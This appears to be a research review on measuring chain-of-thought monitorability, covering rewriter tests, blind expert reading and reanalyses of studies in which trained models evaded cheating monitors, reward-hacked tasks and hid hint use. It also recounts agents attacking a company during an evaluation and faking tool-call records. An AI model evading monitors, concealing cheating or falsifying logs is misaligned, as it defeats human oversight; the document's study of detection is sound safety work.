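Both rewriters raise the detection rate by 30 points, but the suspicious one has made honest and cheating transcripts harder to tell apart.

Transcripts of honest runs can't show whether the rewriter correctly infers cheating from faint hints, because they contain no such hints. To test for this, the investigator can take transcripts of cheating in which the evidence has been located, delete those passages, and have the rewriter rewrite the rest. The monitor should score both the shortened originals and the rewritten versions. If it flags 3 of 50 shortened originals and 15 of the 50 rewritten versions, the rewriter is adding its own inferences.

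Some precautions make the problem less likely. The rewriter shouldn't see the label, the final output or a description of the behaviour the monitor is looking for. It can work on short pieces and mark phrases it can't interpret instead of guessing. Investigators should keep the original beside the rewritten version so that others can check the rewrite. According to Davies and Bearman, a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" alongside excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

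### Naturally illegible reasoning

Some models write unreadable text without being asked to. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that frontier models sometimes put nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce a fragment that the evaluation organisation METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, in which the phrase "Ear illusions" appears shortly before an ordinary remark about final code steps.

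It is hard to say how common illegible reasoning is, because measured rates depend on the judge, the models and the choice of transcripts. Emmons and colleagues found nothing below the middle of their legibility scale, but they scored only correct answers. They say a model is more likely to write confused text when it fails a hard question. We therefore can't assume that their low rate of problems holds for failed runs, or for runs where a model misbehaves.

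Jose's removal result suggests that the models needed the strange passages, but it has several possible explanations. The passages may carry meaning that only the model can read, they may be filler that gives the model more computation before it answers, or their removal may disrupt the surrounding reasoning. An investigator could replace each passage with meaningless filler of the same length, and separately remove equally long readable passages. If filler restores performance, the model didn't need the content, and a monitor loses nothing by failing to decode it.

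Making models write more readably can make them perform worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its developers found that penalizing this improved readability but harmed performance. Sullivan and Koller offer a general proof that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can earn. Their definition of drift covers the model's answers as well as its reasoning, so a model that solved more problems than people can would count as having drifted even if its wording stayed the same. They argue that its words would then have changed meaning. The proof also doesn't establish how much reward is lost, which a developer needs to know.

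### Telling unreadable text from missing content

The reading tests above don't distinguish text that a reader can't follow from text that lacks a necessary step.

Missing content can be common even when the reasoning looks normal. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics problems in which a program can verify the written reasoning. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems of depth 15 and 31.6% at depth 23. A careful reader of those traces would find that the steps didn't support the answer, and clearer wording wouldn't help. In tests with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of influenced cases.

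No single test separates the two problems reliably, but several together usually will.

| Test | If the text is unreadable | If the content is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Score legibility and coverage separately | Legibility is low, and coverage may be high once someone decodes the text | Legibility is high and coverage is low |
| Rewrite the text in plain language | Detection rises | Detection stays about the same |
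| Give the text back to the model that wrote it | It learns more from the text than an equally capable reader does | It learns no more than the other reader |
| Ask a strong reader to mark what it can't interpret | It marks the passages that matter | It understands every sentence but finds no evidence |

The third test needs a comparison in which the model doesn't see the text, since it may already know the answer. The second test can fail if the rewriter can't read the text either. To check for this, the investigator can take transcripts that the monitor understands, damage them in a known way, and see whether the rewriter restores detection. If the rewriter can't undo a simple set of abbreviations, we learn little from its failure on stranger text.

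Suppose a monitor misses 60 confirmed cases, then catches 25 of them after a rewriter that has passed these checks rewrites the text. Strong readers understand every sentence in another 30 and find no sign of the behaviour. Nobody can interpret the key passages in the last 5. For this monitor, 25 of the misses were due to unreadable text and 30 to missing content. The investigator should report the remaining 5 as undetermined, because the undeciphered passages may or may not contain evidence of the behaviour.

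## What human experts can read in a chain of thought

Most of the tests above rely on a model to read the text, whether as monitor, rater or rewriter. Human readers provide a check that doesn't depend on a model's reading ability. If experts with plenty of time find evidence that a monitor missed in the same transcripts, the text was legible and the monitor failed.

When experts find nothing in a chain of thought, the reasoning may still be legible, because they may be tired or not know the subject well enough. People also read some kinds of text worse than models do, as the students did with the compressed shorthand in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who were asked how they look for errors in reasoning traces said that long traces overwhelmed them and that they struggled to follow reasoning that branched or corrected itself. Some started from the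 plan and others from the key assumptions, so two equally careful readers may not examine the same passages.

Expert reading therefore gives a lower bound on what someone could recover from a text, as Emmons and colleagues note about human monitorability in general. The true amount may be much higher. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks on which human reviewers and carefully prompted model monitors often did no better than chance. An ensemble of methods beat the human baseline on six of seven tasks, but some of those methods used the model's internal activations, so the result doesn't prove that the text contained the answers.

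One of the tasks in a post by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues gives clearer evidence. A monitor sees the beginning of a chain of thought and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. After tuning on other kinds of problem, GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in at least 93% of cases, although the true rate was 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better with the same text. So the text contained a usable pattern that a capable model missed, and a person would probably have trouble seeing it too.

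### What people have found in reasoning traces

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones. They used 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving grade-school math problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence changed in meaning.

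Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. Participants averaged 29% correct, when guessing would give 25%, and the best scored 48%. Those with scientific or technical backgrounds did no better than the rest, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

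Choosing the sentence whose deletion would change a later sentence is a harder and stranger task than monitoring. In one question, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it changed the target from "Each sprint is 60 meters" to a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". A reader could understand every word and still get this wrong. The study is a good reason to distrust readers' explanations of why a model did something, even when the readers agree. But a monitor only needs evidence that the behaviour occurred, and a stated plan to return fixed answers is evidence whether or not it influenced the next sentence.

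Experts have done better at finding specific faults. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 raw traces from OpenAI's o3-mini-high on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The mathematicians found hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas, in about 75% of the traces. They also identified correct answers that the model had partly guessed. In one case, it reached the answer by making a correct conjecture that it never tried to prove. Such a shortcut isn't visible in the final answer, so the mathematicians must have found it in the reasoning. The survey didn't measure how many shortcuts they missed or how often they would have mistakenly seen one in a sound solution.

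None of these studies shows how often experts catch misbehaviour that a monitor has missed, so an investigator has to measure that separately.

### Reading without the answer

A monitoring study could adapt the procedure from *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). Six volunteers judged whether reasoning traces contained a change of approach. They first practised on examples with immediate feedback, then read the traces in random order, without knowing which model had produced them or whether the answers were correct. They could also record their confidence, the location of the first clue and a one-sentence explanation.

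For a monitoring study, the procedure would be:

1. Recruit readers who know the subject, and let them practise on transcripts outside the test set.
2. Draw confirmed misses at random. Add at least as many clean transcripts from the same model and tasks, along with some true cases that the monitor caught, and shuffle them all.
3. Remove the labels and the monitor's verdicts from the files.
4. Show the readers what the monitor saw, with the same description of the behaviour. If the monitor saw only the chain of thought, so should they.
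5. Ask for a verdict, a confidence rating and the passage that supports the verdict, and record the time taken.
6. Have at least two people read each transcript separately, and report how often they agreed before they discussed their answers.

The clean transcripts show how often the readers flag honest runs. The investigator can also use the confidence ratings to set a threshold for the readers and compare them with the monitor at the same false positive rate. The share of monitor-caught cases that the readers miss gives a rough estimate of their miss rate. This estimate is probably too low, because the evidence the monitor found is likely to be plainer than the evidence it missed. If reading times show that the readers made many of their catches late in long sessions, they might find more with extra time.

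Removing condition labels from the files is safer than asking readers to ignore them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a model's factual errors, one annotator worked from a form that omitted the name of the experimental condition. Random selection matters because easy cases make readers look more reliable than they are. In a pilot for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model and a human reader gave chains of thought the same labels 91% of the time on one dataset. But that figure came from 23 items in an easy group, and a larger study with two annotators did not reproduce it.

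The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of transcripts on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader flags a transcript. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both readers flag very few transcripts, kappa can be low even when they agree on most of them. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) dealt with this by giving human readers equal numbers of items that a model judge had passed and failed.

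Low agreement may also mean the definition is vague. Annotators of reasoning traces in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) had a kappa of only 0.29 on one group of models, and 0.48 after the researchers revised the labelling scheme. If two experts disagree about what counts as cheating, their failure to flag a transcript is weak evidence that the transcript is illegible.

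### Reading again with the answer

After the blind reading, the investigator tells the experts what the model did in the cases they missed and asks them to look for evidence again. This helps separate evidence that is hard to find from evidence that is absent. For example, an expert who learns that a program returns fixed answers to two tests may then recognize a casual remark about "the two inputs" as evidence. Some studies of reasoning errors use only informed reading. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), three researchers independently looked for the first mistake in traces they already knew had led to a wrong output.

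A serious weakness of informed reading is that hindsight makes vague text look incriminating. A reader who knows that the model cheated may take "Let's keep this simple" as a decision to hard-code the tests, though the same remark would be ordinary in an honest run. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people who believed that AI can't think tended to overrate the logic of texts written by humans. That study was about beliefs rather than hindsight, but it shows that readers' expectations can affect how they judge reasoning.

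To measure the effect of hindsight, the investigator can attach the same accusation to some clean transcripts. The readers should know that some accusations are false, but not which ones. If they find "evidence" in 10% of the clean transcripts, they will probably also find it in about 10% of the true cases that contain none. This works only if nothing else in the transcript disproves the accusation. For example, readers who can see that a program doesn't hard-code anything will know at once that an accusation of hard-coding is false.

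As a further check, someone who hasn't seen the labels can judge a mix of the passages that the readers copied out from clean and cheating runs.

### Fifty missed cases

In an invented example, a monitor catches 50 of 100 true cases, and an audit confirms that the labels of the 50 misses are correct. Two experts read the misses blind, mixed with 50 clean transcripts. One catches 16 of the misses and the other catches 15. Both catch 11 of the same ones, so together they catch 20. Each also flags a different clean transcript.

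The experts then reread the other 30 misses after being told what the model did. They also reread 30 clean transcripts after being told, falsely, that the model did the same thing. They point to evidence in 10 of the misses and 3 of the clean transcripts. They find none in the remaining 20 misses.

| Result | Misses | What it supports | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught blind | 20 | The text was legible to experts, and the monitor failed | About one may be a lucky guess |
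| Found only with the answer | 10 | The evidence was there but hard to find | About two may be due to hindsight |
| Nothing found | 20 | These experts can't recover the evidence, which may be absent | A better reader might find some |

The estimate of one lucky guess comes from the blind reading, in which the experts flagged 4% of the clean transcripts. To correct for hindsight, let x be the number of the 30 reread misses that contain real evidence. The experts reported evidence in 3 of the 30 clean transcripts, or 10%. If they also report it in 10% of the misses that contain none, the 10 misses in which they reported evidence give x + 0.1 × (30 − x) = 10, so x is about 8. If they had reported evidence in 9 of the clean transcripts, x would be only one or two, and the informed reading would have added almost nothing.

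After these corrections, and assuming that the monitor's 50 catches all rested on readable evidence, the readable share is at least 69% for experts reading blind. The monitor's catch rate on those cases is 50 out of 69, or 72%. Including evidence that experts found only when given the answer raises the readable share to 77% and lowers the catch rate to 65%. The 69% figure is more relevant to deployment, because an overseer doesn't know in advance what the model did. A stronger monitor might catch the eight cases that experts could read only with the answer, but the experts have not shown that anyone can do so without it.

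The evidence may be in passages the experts could not understand, so it would be wrong to report the last 20 as proven obfuscation.

The two experts agree on 89 of the 100 transcripts in the blind reading, which gives a kappa of 0.60. (If each had flagged half the transcripts, the same level of agreement would have given 0.78.) Their overlap also provides an estimate of how many cases they both missed. Ecologists use a similar calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. If the experts' catches are independent, the number of cases that readers like them could catch is about

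16 × 15 / 11 ≈ 22

This suggests that they missed only about two between them, but the informed reading found about eight. The estimate was too low because the experts' catches weren't independent, since both tended to catch the plain cases and miss the subtle ones. A large overlap between readers is therefore weak evidence that little remains to be found.

The sample is also small. If the 50 misses were drawn at random from a much larger set, blind experts would catch between 28% and 54% of that set.

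### Long transcripts

A 20,000-token transcript contains roughly 15,000 words and takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Two experts who each read 100 such transcripts would need a combined 200 hours for a first reading. At the same speed, one person would need about 50 hours to read a million-token transcript.

Real investigations can be much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them several million tokens long. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in API credits.

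The investigators tried to check the agents' work, but excerpts of the reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and they remained unsure what some phrases meant. The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One search was for transcripts containing fake records of tool calls, in which the command shown wasn't the one that ran. The agents found 96 such transcripts but missed several others, including the one from the agent that had started the main message board used in the attack. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that reading everything by hand would have been completely infeasible.

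Most studies will therefore have to have human experts read a sample of the transcripts. The investigator should draw whole transcripts at random, because a keyword search will mostly find the plainest evidence. Reading random segments saves time but often misses isolated remarks. If a transcript has one revealing passage, a reader who sees a random 5% of the text has a 5% chance of finding it. If it has ten scattered through the text, the chance of finding at least one is about 40%.

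Experts could instead read only the reasoning just before the action in question, along with matching sections of clean transcripts. Any evidence they find still counts, but their search is easier than the monitor's was, and they may miss a plan that the model made much earlier. Summaries can't replace the original reasoning in a test of what it reveals, because they may leave out the remark that matters. They are easier to read, though. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as easier to understand than the reasoning itself.

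### Combining experts and models

People and models may notice different things. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a person and a model judge read the same 100 reasoning traces and marked those in which the model questioned a source. The person marked 11 traces that the judge did not, and the judge marked 8 that the person did not. Some of these marks were probably mistakes, but the person's extra cases included subtle caveats.

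An investigator can get the best available reader by pooling the blind experts with several strong models. A case counts as readable if any of them quotes a passage that an expert who doesn't know the label accepts as evidence. Suppose a strong model quotes such passages in 4 of the 30 misses that the blind experts didn't catch. The pool's readable share is then at least 73%, compared with 69% for the blind experts alone.

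The same rule has to apply to clean transcripts, because each additional reader can add false positives. Checking the quoted passages should remove some of these, and the investigator should report the remaining false positive rate.

The models in the pool need checking too. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. Some of the agents in the attack were running the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. A pool should therefore include models from more than one developer, and experts should read a random sample of the transcripts in which the models found nothing.

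## Rereading published findings of obfuscation

Few published detection rates come with positive controls, blind expert readings or a second monitor. Without these, readers can only use what the paper discloses to judge whether a low rate is due to the model or the monitor, though this is sometimes enough to change the conclusion.

### What a paper has to disclose

The last column of this table compares the list with the indicators that Davies and Bearman want developers to publish.

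| What to disclose | What a reader can't judge without it | Among Davies and Bearman's indicators? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model, version, full prompt and reasoning budget | Whether a better monitor or a clearer brief would have caught more | Partly: material differences between the tested monitor and the one in use |
| What the monitor saw: reasoning, actions, output or a summary | Whether its catches came from the reasoning | Yes: results for actions only, reasoning only and both |
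| The threshold, the clean transcripts behind it and the false positive rate | Whether the text changed or only the scores shifted | No |
| How the labels arose, and the result of any audit | Whether the missed cases were real | No |
| Other monitors tried, and any monitor that took part in training | Whether the failure belongs to one monitor | No |
| Positive and negative controls | How much plain evidence the monitor misses | No |
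| The transcripts | Whether anyone else could get a different result from the same text | Yes: raw reasoning for qualified outsiders |

Davies and Bearman chose five indicators from 21 candidates. Their indicator for detection is the share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system in standard scenarios. They leave the method open so that developers can use the best test available and have no fixed benchmark to game. That is sensible for a policy meant to last, but two developers could both comply while one allows 1% false positives and the other 10%. In the earlier example, that difference alone doubled the detection rate.

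They also suggest that when several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken link in their chain of five conditions shows where monitoring first failed. By this rule, a weak monitor would produce poor detection but good scores for legibility and faithfulness (whether the text reflects the computation the model performed). This inference is not reliable, because their legibility score comes from tasks the model solves, so a model could score well and still leave out the evidence when it cheats. Their faithfulness tests also include checking whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, and the result depends heavily on who does the checking.

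The audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully reported how much the reasoning adds to monitoring but only partly reported the other four indicators. Of the recommendations, access to raw reasoning would help most in determining whether a low score comes from a weak monitor or illegible reasoning. An outside evaluator with the transcripts could run other monitors and audit the labels even if the developer had done neither.

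### Three ways of scoring the same reasoning

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the choice of checker matters. Twelve open-weight models, with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters, answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 runs in which a model switched to the hinted answer and scored the same chains of thought in three ways:

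- A program searched for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of runs.
- A pipeline used the same program first. Where it found nothing, a panel of three language models voted. The pipeline found an acknowledgement in 82.6% of runs.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It accepted 69.7%.

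For individual models, the gap between the pipeline and Sonnet ranged from 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points. The largest gap was for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 98.9% under the pipeline, the highest of the twelve models, but 68.3% under Sonnet, which put it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the pipeline, with 71.9%, to third under Sonnet, with 81.0%. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

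The gap also depended on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Runs | Pipeline accepted | Sonnet accepted | Accepted only by the pipeline | Accepted only by Sonnet | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone favours an answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata (the answer appears in data about the question) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
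| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader (the answer appears in grading material) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

Some of the change in rankings may come from differences in which hints influenced each model. A model influenced mostly by sycophancy hints would have a large gap even if it wrote just like the others. This can hardly explain why OLMo-3.1-32B scored 9.1 points higher with Sonnet. Sonnet gave higher scores only on metadata hints, by 9.5 points, so nearly all of OLMo's cases would have to involve metadata hints.

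The overall rates also understate the disagreement. The pipeline's and Sonnet's rates differ by 12.9 points, but the two gave different verdicts on 27% of the runs, and many of those differences cancel out. Both accepted the same 63% of the chains of thought, and at least one accepted 90%. Young recommends reporting a range such as 69.7% to 82.6%, but the range from 63% to 90% better shows how many individual verdicts depend on the method.

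### A stricter definition or a weaker reader?

Young's explanation is that the pattern search detects mentions of the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the reasoning depends on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent work.

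We can test this explanation by looking at which method accepted the cases they disagreed on. A response that gives a hint as its reason also mentions the hint, so if both methods worked perfectly, the pipeline would accept every case Sonnet accepted, and every disagreement would be a case that only the pipeline accepted. This is almost exactly what happened for sycophancy hints, where the pipeline alone accepted 883 cases and Sonnet alone accepted 2. Given how often each method accepted these cases, κ could not have been higher than about 0.064, so the very low observed value of 0.06 does not indicate near-random disagreement.

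Across all five kinds of hint, 2,046 disagreements go in the direction that a stricter definition predicts. In the other 722, about a quarter, Sonnet found a mention and the pipeline didn't, which strictness can't explain. Either the pipeline missed a mention, or Sonnet accepted something too vague. In Young's example, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format". Sonnet took this as a reference to the metadata hint, while the pattern search found none of its keywords. Two-thirds of the disagreements about metadata hints go in this direction, as do 42% of those about grader hints, although the two methods' overall rates for grader hints are within 3 points of each other.

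Some of these cases are probably plain monitor weakness. The panel of language models saw no more than 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, so it would have missed a late mention in unexpected words. The difference between the pattern search and the full pipeline also looks like weakness, because both look for roughly the same thing. Adding the panel raised the overall rate by 8 points, and the rate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 37.5% to 67.4%. If the panel was right, a study that used only the pattern search would have made that model look far more secretive than it was. (Young's results for the pattern search are not entirely consistent, since the rates by kind of hint average about 82% instead of 74.4%. The other two methods don't have this problem.)

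Differences in strictness therefore explain at most about three-quarters of the disagreement between the pipeline and Sonnet. The true share may be lower, because Sonnet may also have missed acknowledgements that met its own standard, and the panel may have accepted texts that never mentioned the hint. Young had no human labels to check for such errors.

A small crossed experiment would settle much of this. Each judge would answer two questions about the same chains of thought, whether the text mentions the hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason. Suppose Sonnet accepted 95% of the sycophancy cases under the first question and 54% under the second. The difference in definition would then account for 41 of the 43 points between Sonnet and the pipeline. The experiment would be cheap, because Young has published the prompts and the verdict on every case, and Sonnet's judgements on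 all 10,276 runs cost $49.

Even a perfect answer to either question wouldn't measure monitorability. Young scored only runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so we can't calculate a false positive rate for any of the methods. A model that notices a hint and rejects it will often mention it too. Without runs in which the model rejected the hint, we can't tell whether the pipeline separates influenced answers from uninfluenced ones better than Sonnet does or just has a lower threshold. As in other tests with hints, the labels for single runs are also uncertain, so some of the models that claimed to have worked out the answer independently may have been right.

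In the professor example, an overseer can see both the suggestion and the answer that matches it in the text, so the example isn't obfuscation in the sense of hidden evidence. But the model's account of how much the suggestion mattered may be misleading.

### The 39% reported for DeepSeek-R1

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, contains the often-quoted result that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. This does not necessarily mean that the model concealed the hint's influence in the other 61% of cases.

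Young got much higher rates for the same model: 74.8% with Sonnet, 91.6% with the pattern search and 94.8% with the pipeline. If the pattern search is as precise as Young intended, at most about 8% of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought in this dataset never mentioned the hint. Many of the others that Sonnet rejected mentioned the hint but didn't present it as a reason.

A difference in definitions may not explain the 39%. In Young's data, changing the method moves DeepSeek-R1's score by 20 points, from 94.8% to 74.8%. Another 36 points separate 74.8% from 39%, and both of those figures come from judges based on Sonnet. The two studies also used different prompts and different versions of the model, and may have given their judges different instructions. Young describes the three numbers as measurements of different constructs, but nobody has shown that this explains the 36-point gap. Running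 both judges on both sets of transcripts would show how much of that gap comes from the judge.

The 39% is therefore the share of cases that one judge accepted under one set of instructions. If that judge rarely accepted a text that didn't acknowledge the hint, then roughly 39% or more of the texts did acknowledge it. We can't tell from this figure what the remaining 61% contained, and it can be soundly compared with another model's score only if the same judge scored both.

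### Training against a monitor

Training studies make a stronger claim than studies of hints, because they report that a model's reasoning became harder to monitor over time. In the best-known example, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model in training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to keep cheating without showing those signs.

A result like this shows that the model learned to get past the monitor that set the penalty, but not that other readers would fail. The model may have learned that monitor's weaknesses, such as a phrase the monitor always accepts, or it may have stopped writing down the evidence. To tell these apart, the investigator needs a held-out monitor, one that wasn't used to train the model or to choose which version of it to keep.

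In this invented example, both monitors score the same transcripts at a 5% false positive rate:

| | Before training | After training, if the model learned blind spots | After training, if the evidence is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor used in training | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| Held-out monitor | 80% | 75% | 17% |

Only the last column supports the general claim that the reasoning has become illegible or empty of evidence. A held-out monitor from a different developer gives a better test, because one from the same family as the first monitor may miss the same things.

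### The experiments of Anwar and colleagues

Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three tasks with exploitable flaws: coding, mathematics and translating mathematics into Lean. In some runs the reward depended only on the task, while in others the model also lost reward when the monitor, Qwen2.5-7B, judged that the model's reasoning revealed a hack. The accuracy figures came from the same monitor, so in the penalised runs it was grading a model that had been trained against its judgements.

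The runs without a penalty are more informative because no monitor took part in the training, so any monitor is held out. In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in these runs too. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, often with correct steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. They can't have learned this by adapting to the monitor. On the coding task, the monitor stayed accurate without the penalty but became much less accurate with it, so the models may have adapted to that monitor.

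The researchers also repeated the coding and mathematics experiments with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor. They trained new models against the Llama monitor instead of giving it the transcripts from the models trained against Qwen, so this was not a held-out test. The coding results were similar, which shows that a model can learn to evade either monitor, but the experiments did not test whether one model's reasoning would evade both.

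The mathematics results changed more. In two of three runs with the Llama monitor and no further safeguard, the model hardly cheated and the monitor stayed accurate. In the third, the model learned to evade the monitor. But the Llama monitor also had better instructions. Its prompt described the actual flaw, which let wrong negative answers earn full reward, while the Qwen monitor's prompt referred to "patterns or shortcuts" in general. Because the monitoring model and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't show which helped.

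Anwar and colleagues came close to a proper held-out comparison while adjusting the Llama prompt. They ran both monitors on the same 1,000 saved solutions from a model trained without the penalty, half of which were hacks. On the honest half, the Llama monitor's false positive rate fell from 53.1% with the original prompt to 13.4% with the new one, compared with 9.6% for Qwen. The two monitors' detection rates on the 500 hacks would have shown whether Llama could find evidence that Qwen missed.

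Legibility ratings were close to the maximum of 4 both with and without the penalty. Coverage was higher with the penalty, at 1.7 compared with 0.8 on the coding task and 3.3 compared with 2.1 in mathematics. So the models' reasoning looked more complete where the monitor was doing worse.

The monitor's instructions may have encouraged this on the coding task, because they treated the absence of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking. A model could avoid the penalty by describing a general solution and then writing a program that did something else. The same rule would flag terse reasoning from a model that hacks in most runs, even if the text contained no real evidence of cheating.

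### Falling accuracy is not the same as falling detection

The measure of success in these experiments was accuracy, which changes with the amount of cheating. Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B:

| Training reward | Hacking, start → end | Monitor accuracy, start → end | Accuracy at the end if it flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 6% → 83% | 73% → 17% | 17% |
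| Task and monitor penalty | 6% → 98% | 68% → 2% | 2% |
| Task, penalty and information reward | 5% → 18% | 65% → 51% | 82% |

(The information reward favours chains of thought that make the model's output more predictable.)

The first row's fall in accuracy from 73% to 17% doesn't prove that hacks became harder to detect. A monitor that caught 5% of hacks and wrongly flagged 22% of the other runs throughout training would have produced both figures. We do know that detection was poor by the end. Even if every correct verdict had been a caught hack, the monitor would have caught only 21% of hacks in the first row and 2% in the second.

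Detection may have been poor from the start because of how the study defined a hack. Any translation counted as a hack if it compiled and a judge model found it unfaithful to the original statement. Honest mistakes could meet that definition, but the monitor had instructions not to flag them. Early in training, before the model learned to cheat, many of the monitor's misses may have been correct readings of honest reasoning.

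The same problem affects the evidence that the information reward preserves monitorability. That reward almost eliminated hacking on the coding and mathematics tasks, so high accuracy there mostly shows that the monitor passed honest runs. In the last row of the table, a monitor that flagged nothing would have been 31 points more accurate than the one used.

### Misspecified rewards, task by task

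Yan and Hewitt meet the held-out condition more fully. They trained their models only on the output and used neither of their two monitors in training. Both monitors came from OpenAI, as did two of the three trained models, so a monitor from another developer would have been useful. Their overall detection rate of 18% still combines three tasks where detection seems to have failed for different reasons.

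One of their later experiments helps to tell these apart. They gave an untrained copy of each model the trained version's chains of thought and let it write the answer, to see whether the text would lead it to cheat. The experiment also tests whether the untrained model can read the reasoning, because a model that misbehaves in the same way has picked up something in the text that leads to the misbehaviour.

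| Task | Monitorability score (0 to 1) with the stronger monitor | Cheating by the untrained model after reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.08 to 0.31 | 85% to 93% |
| Judging | 0.01 to 0.04 | 75% to 93% |
| Coding | 0.00 to 0.27 | 26% to 36% |

(Each range covers three models.)

On the writing task, the untrained models usually exceeded the word limit after reading the text, although Yan and Hewitt had set the limit so that models would rarely exceed it before training. The long lists of topics in the text were therefore usable evidence in most cases. A monitor could have estimated the answer's length from them, or had the untrained model write an answer and counted the words. To confirm that this works, we would need to run the same test on honest chains of thought and see how often it raises a false alarm. If it rarely does, the readable share on this task is far above the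 overall 21% estimated earlier, and most of the misses were due to the monitor's weakness.

The judging task has a different explanation. The chains of thought often ended with the scores, and the untrained model copied them. The monitor could therefore detect that the model favoured one response, but not that the preference was unjustified, because it lacked the information that people had liked both responses equally. The text rarely gave the preference for Gemini as the reason, so a stronger monitor reading single transcripts would have little more evidence. A monitor that compared many transcripts might detect that Gemini always won.

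The coding result looks most like a case of missing text. In some training runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", while in others it included a draft of the faulty program that a monitor could check. The outcome depended on the random seed. For gpt-oss-20b, the average score was 0.27 and the standard deviation across three seeds was also 0.27. A study with a single seed could have reported either a serious loss of monitorability or a modest one.

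Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the writing prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions. The score fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for one model and from 0.08 to 0.05 for another, but rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for the third, which listed more topics. Monitorability can therefore be poor even when the prompt and reward don't contradict each other.

### Predicting the damage

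Other work in 2026 tries to predict when training will harm the chain of thought. It compares what a reward on the reasoning text encourages with what a reward on the output requires. A reward for writing in capital letters is harmless, because a model can still write that it plans to cheat. A penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with an output reward that the model can earn by cheating. In tests with backdoored code and coin flips, monitorability fell when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not.

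This helps to explain why studies of training disagree, but the prediction covers only part of the problem. Monitors still did badly in Yan and Hewitt's experiments and in the unpenalised runs of Anwar and colleagues, where the models had no reward on the content of their reasoning. Even when the prediction is correct, we still don't know who can read the text. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty pushed the model into ambiguous abbreviations. The penalty didn't come from a monitor, so the model was not adapting to a monitor's blind spots, but a reader who had worked out the abbreviations might still follow the reasoning.

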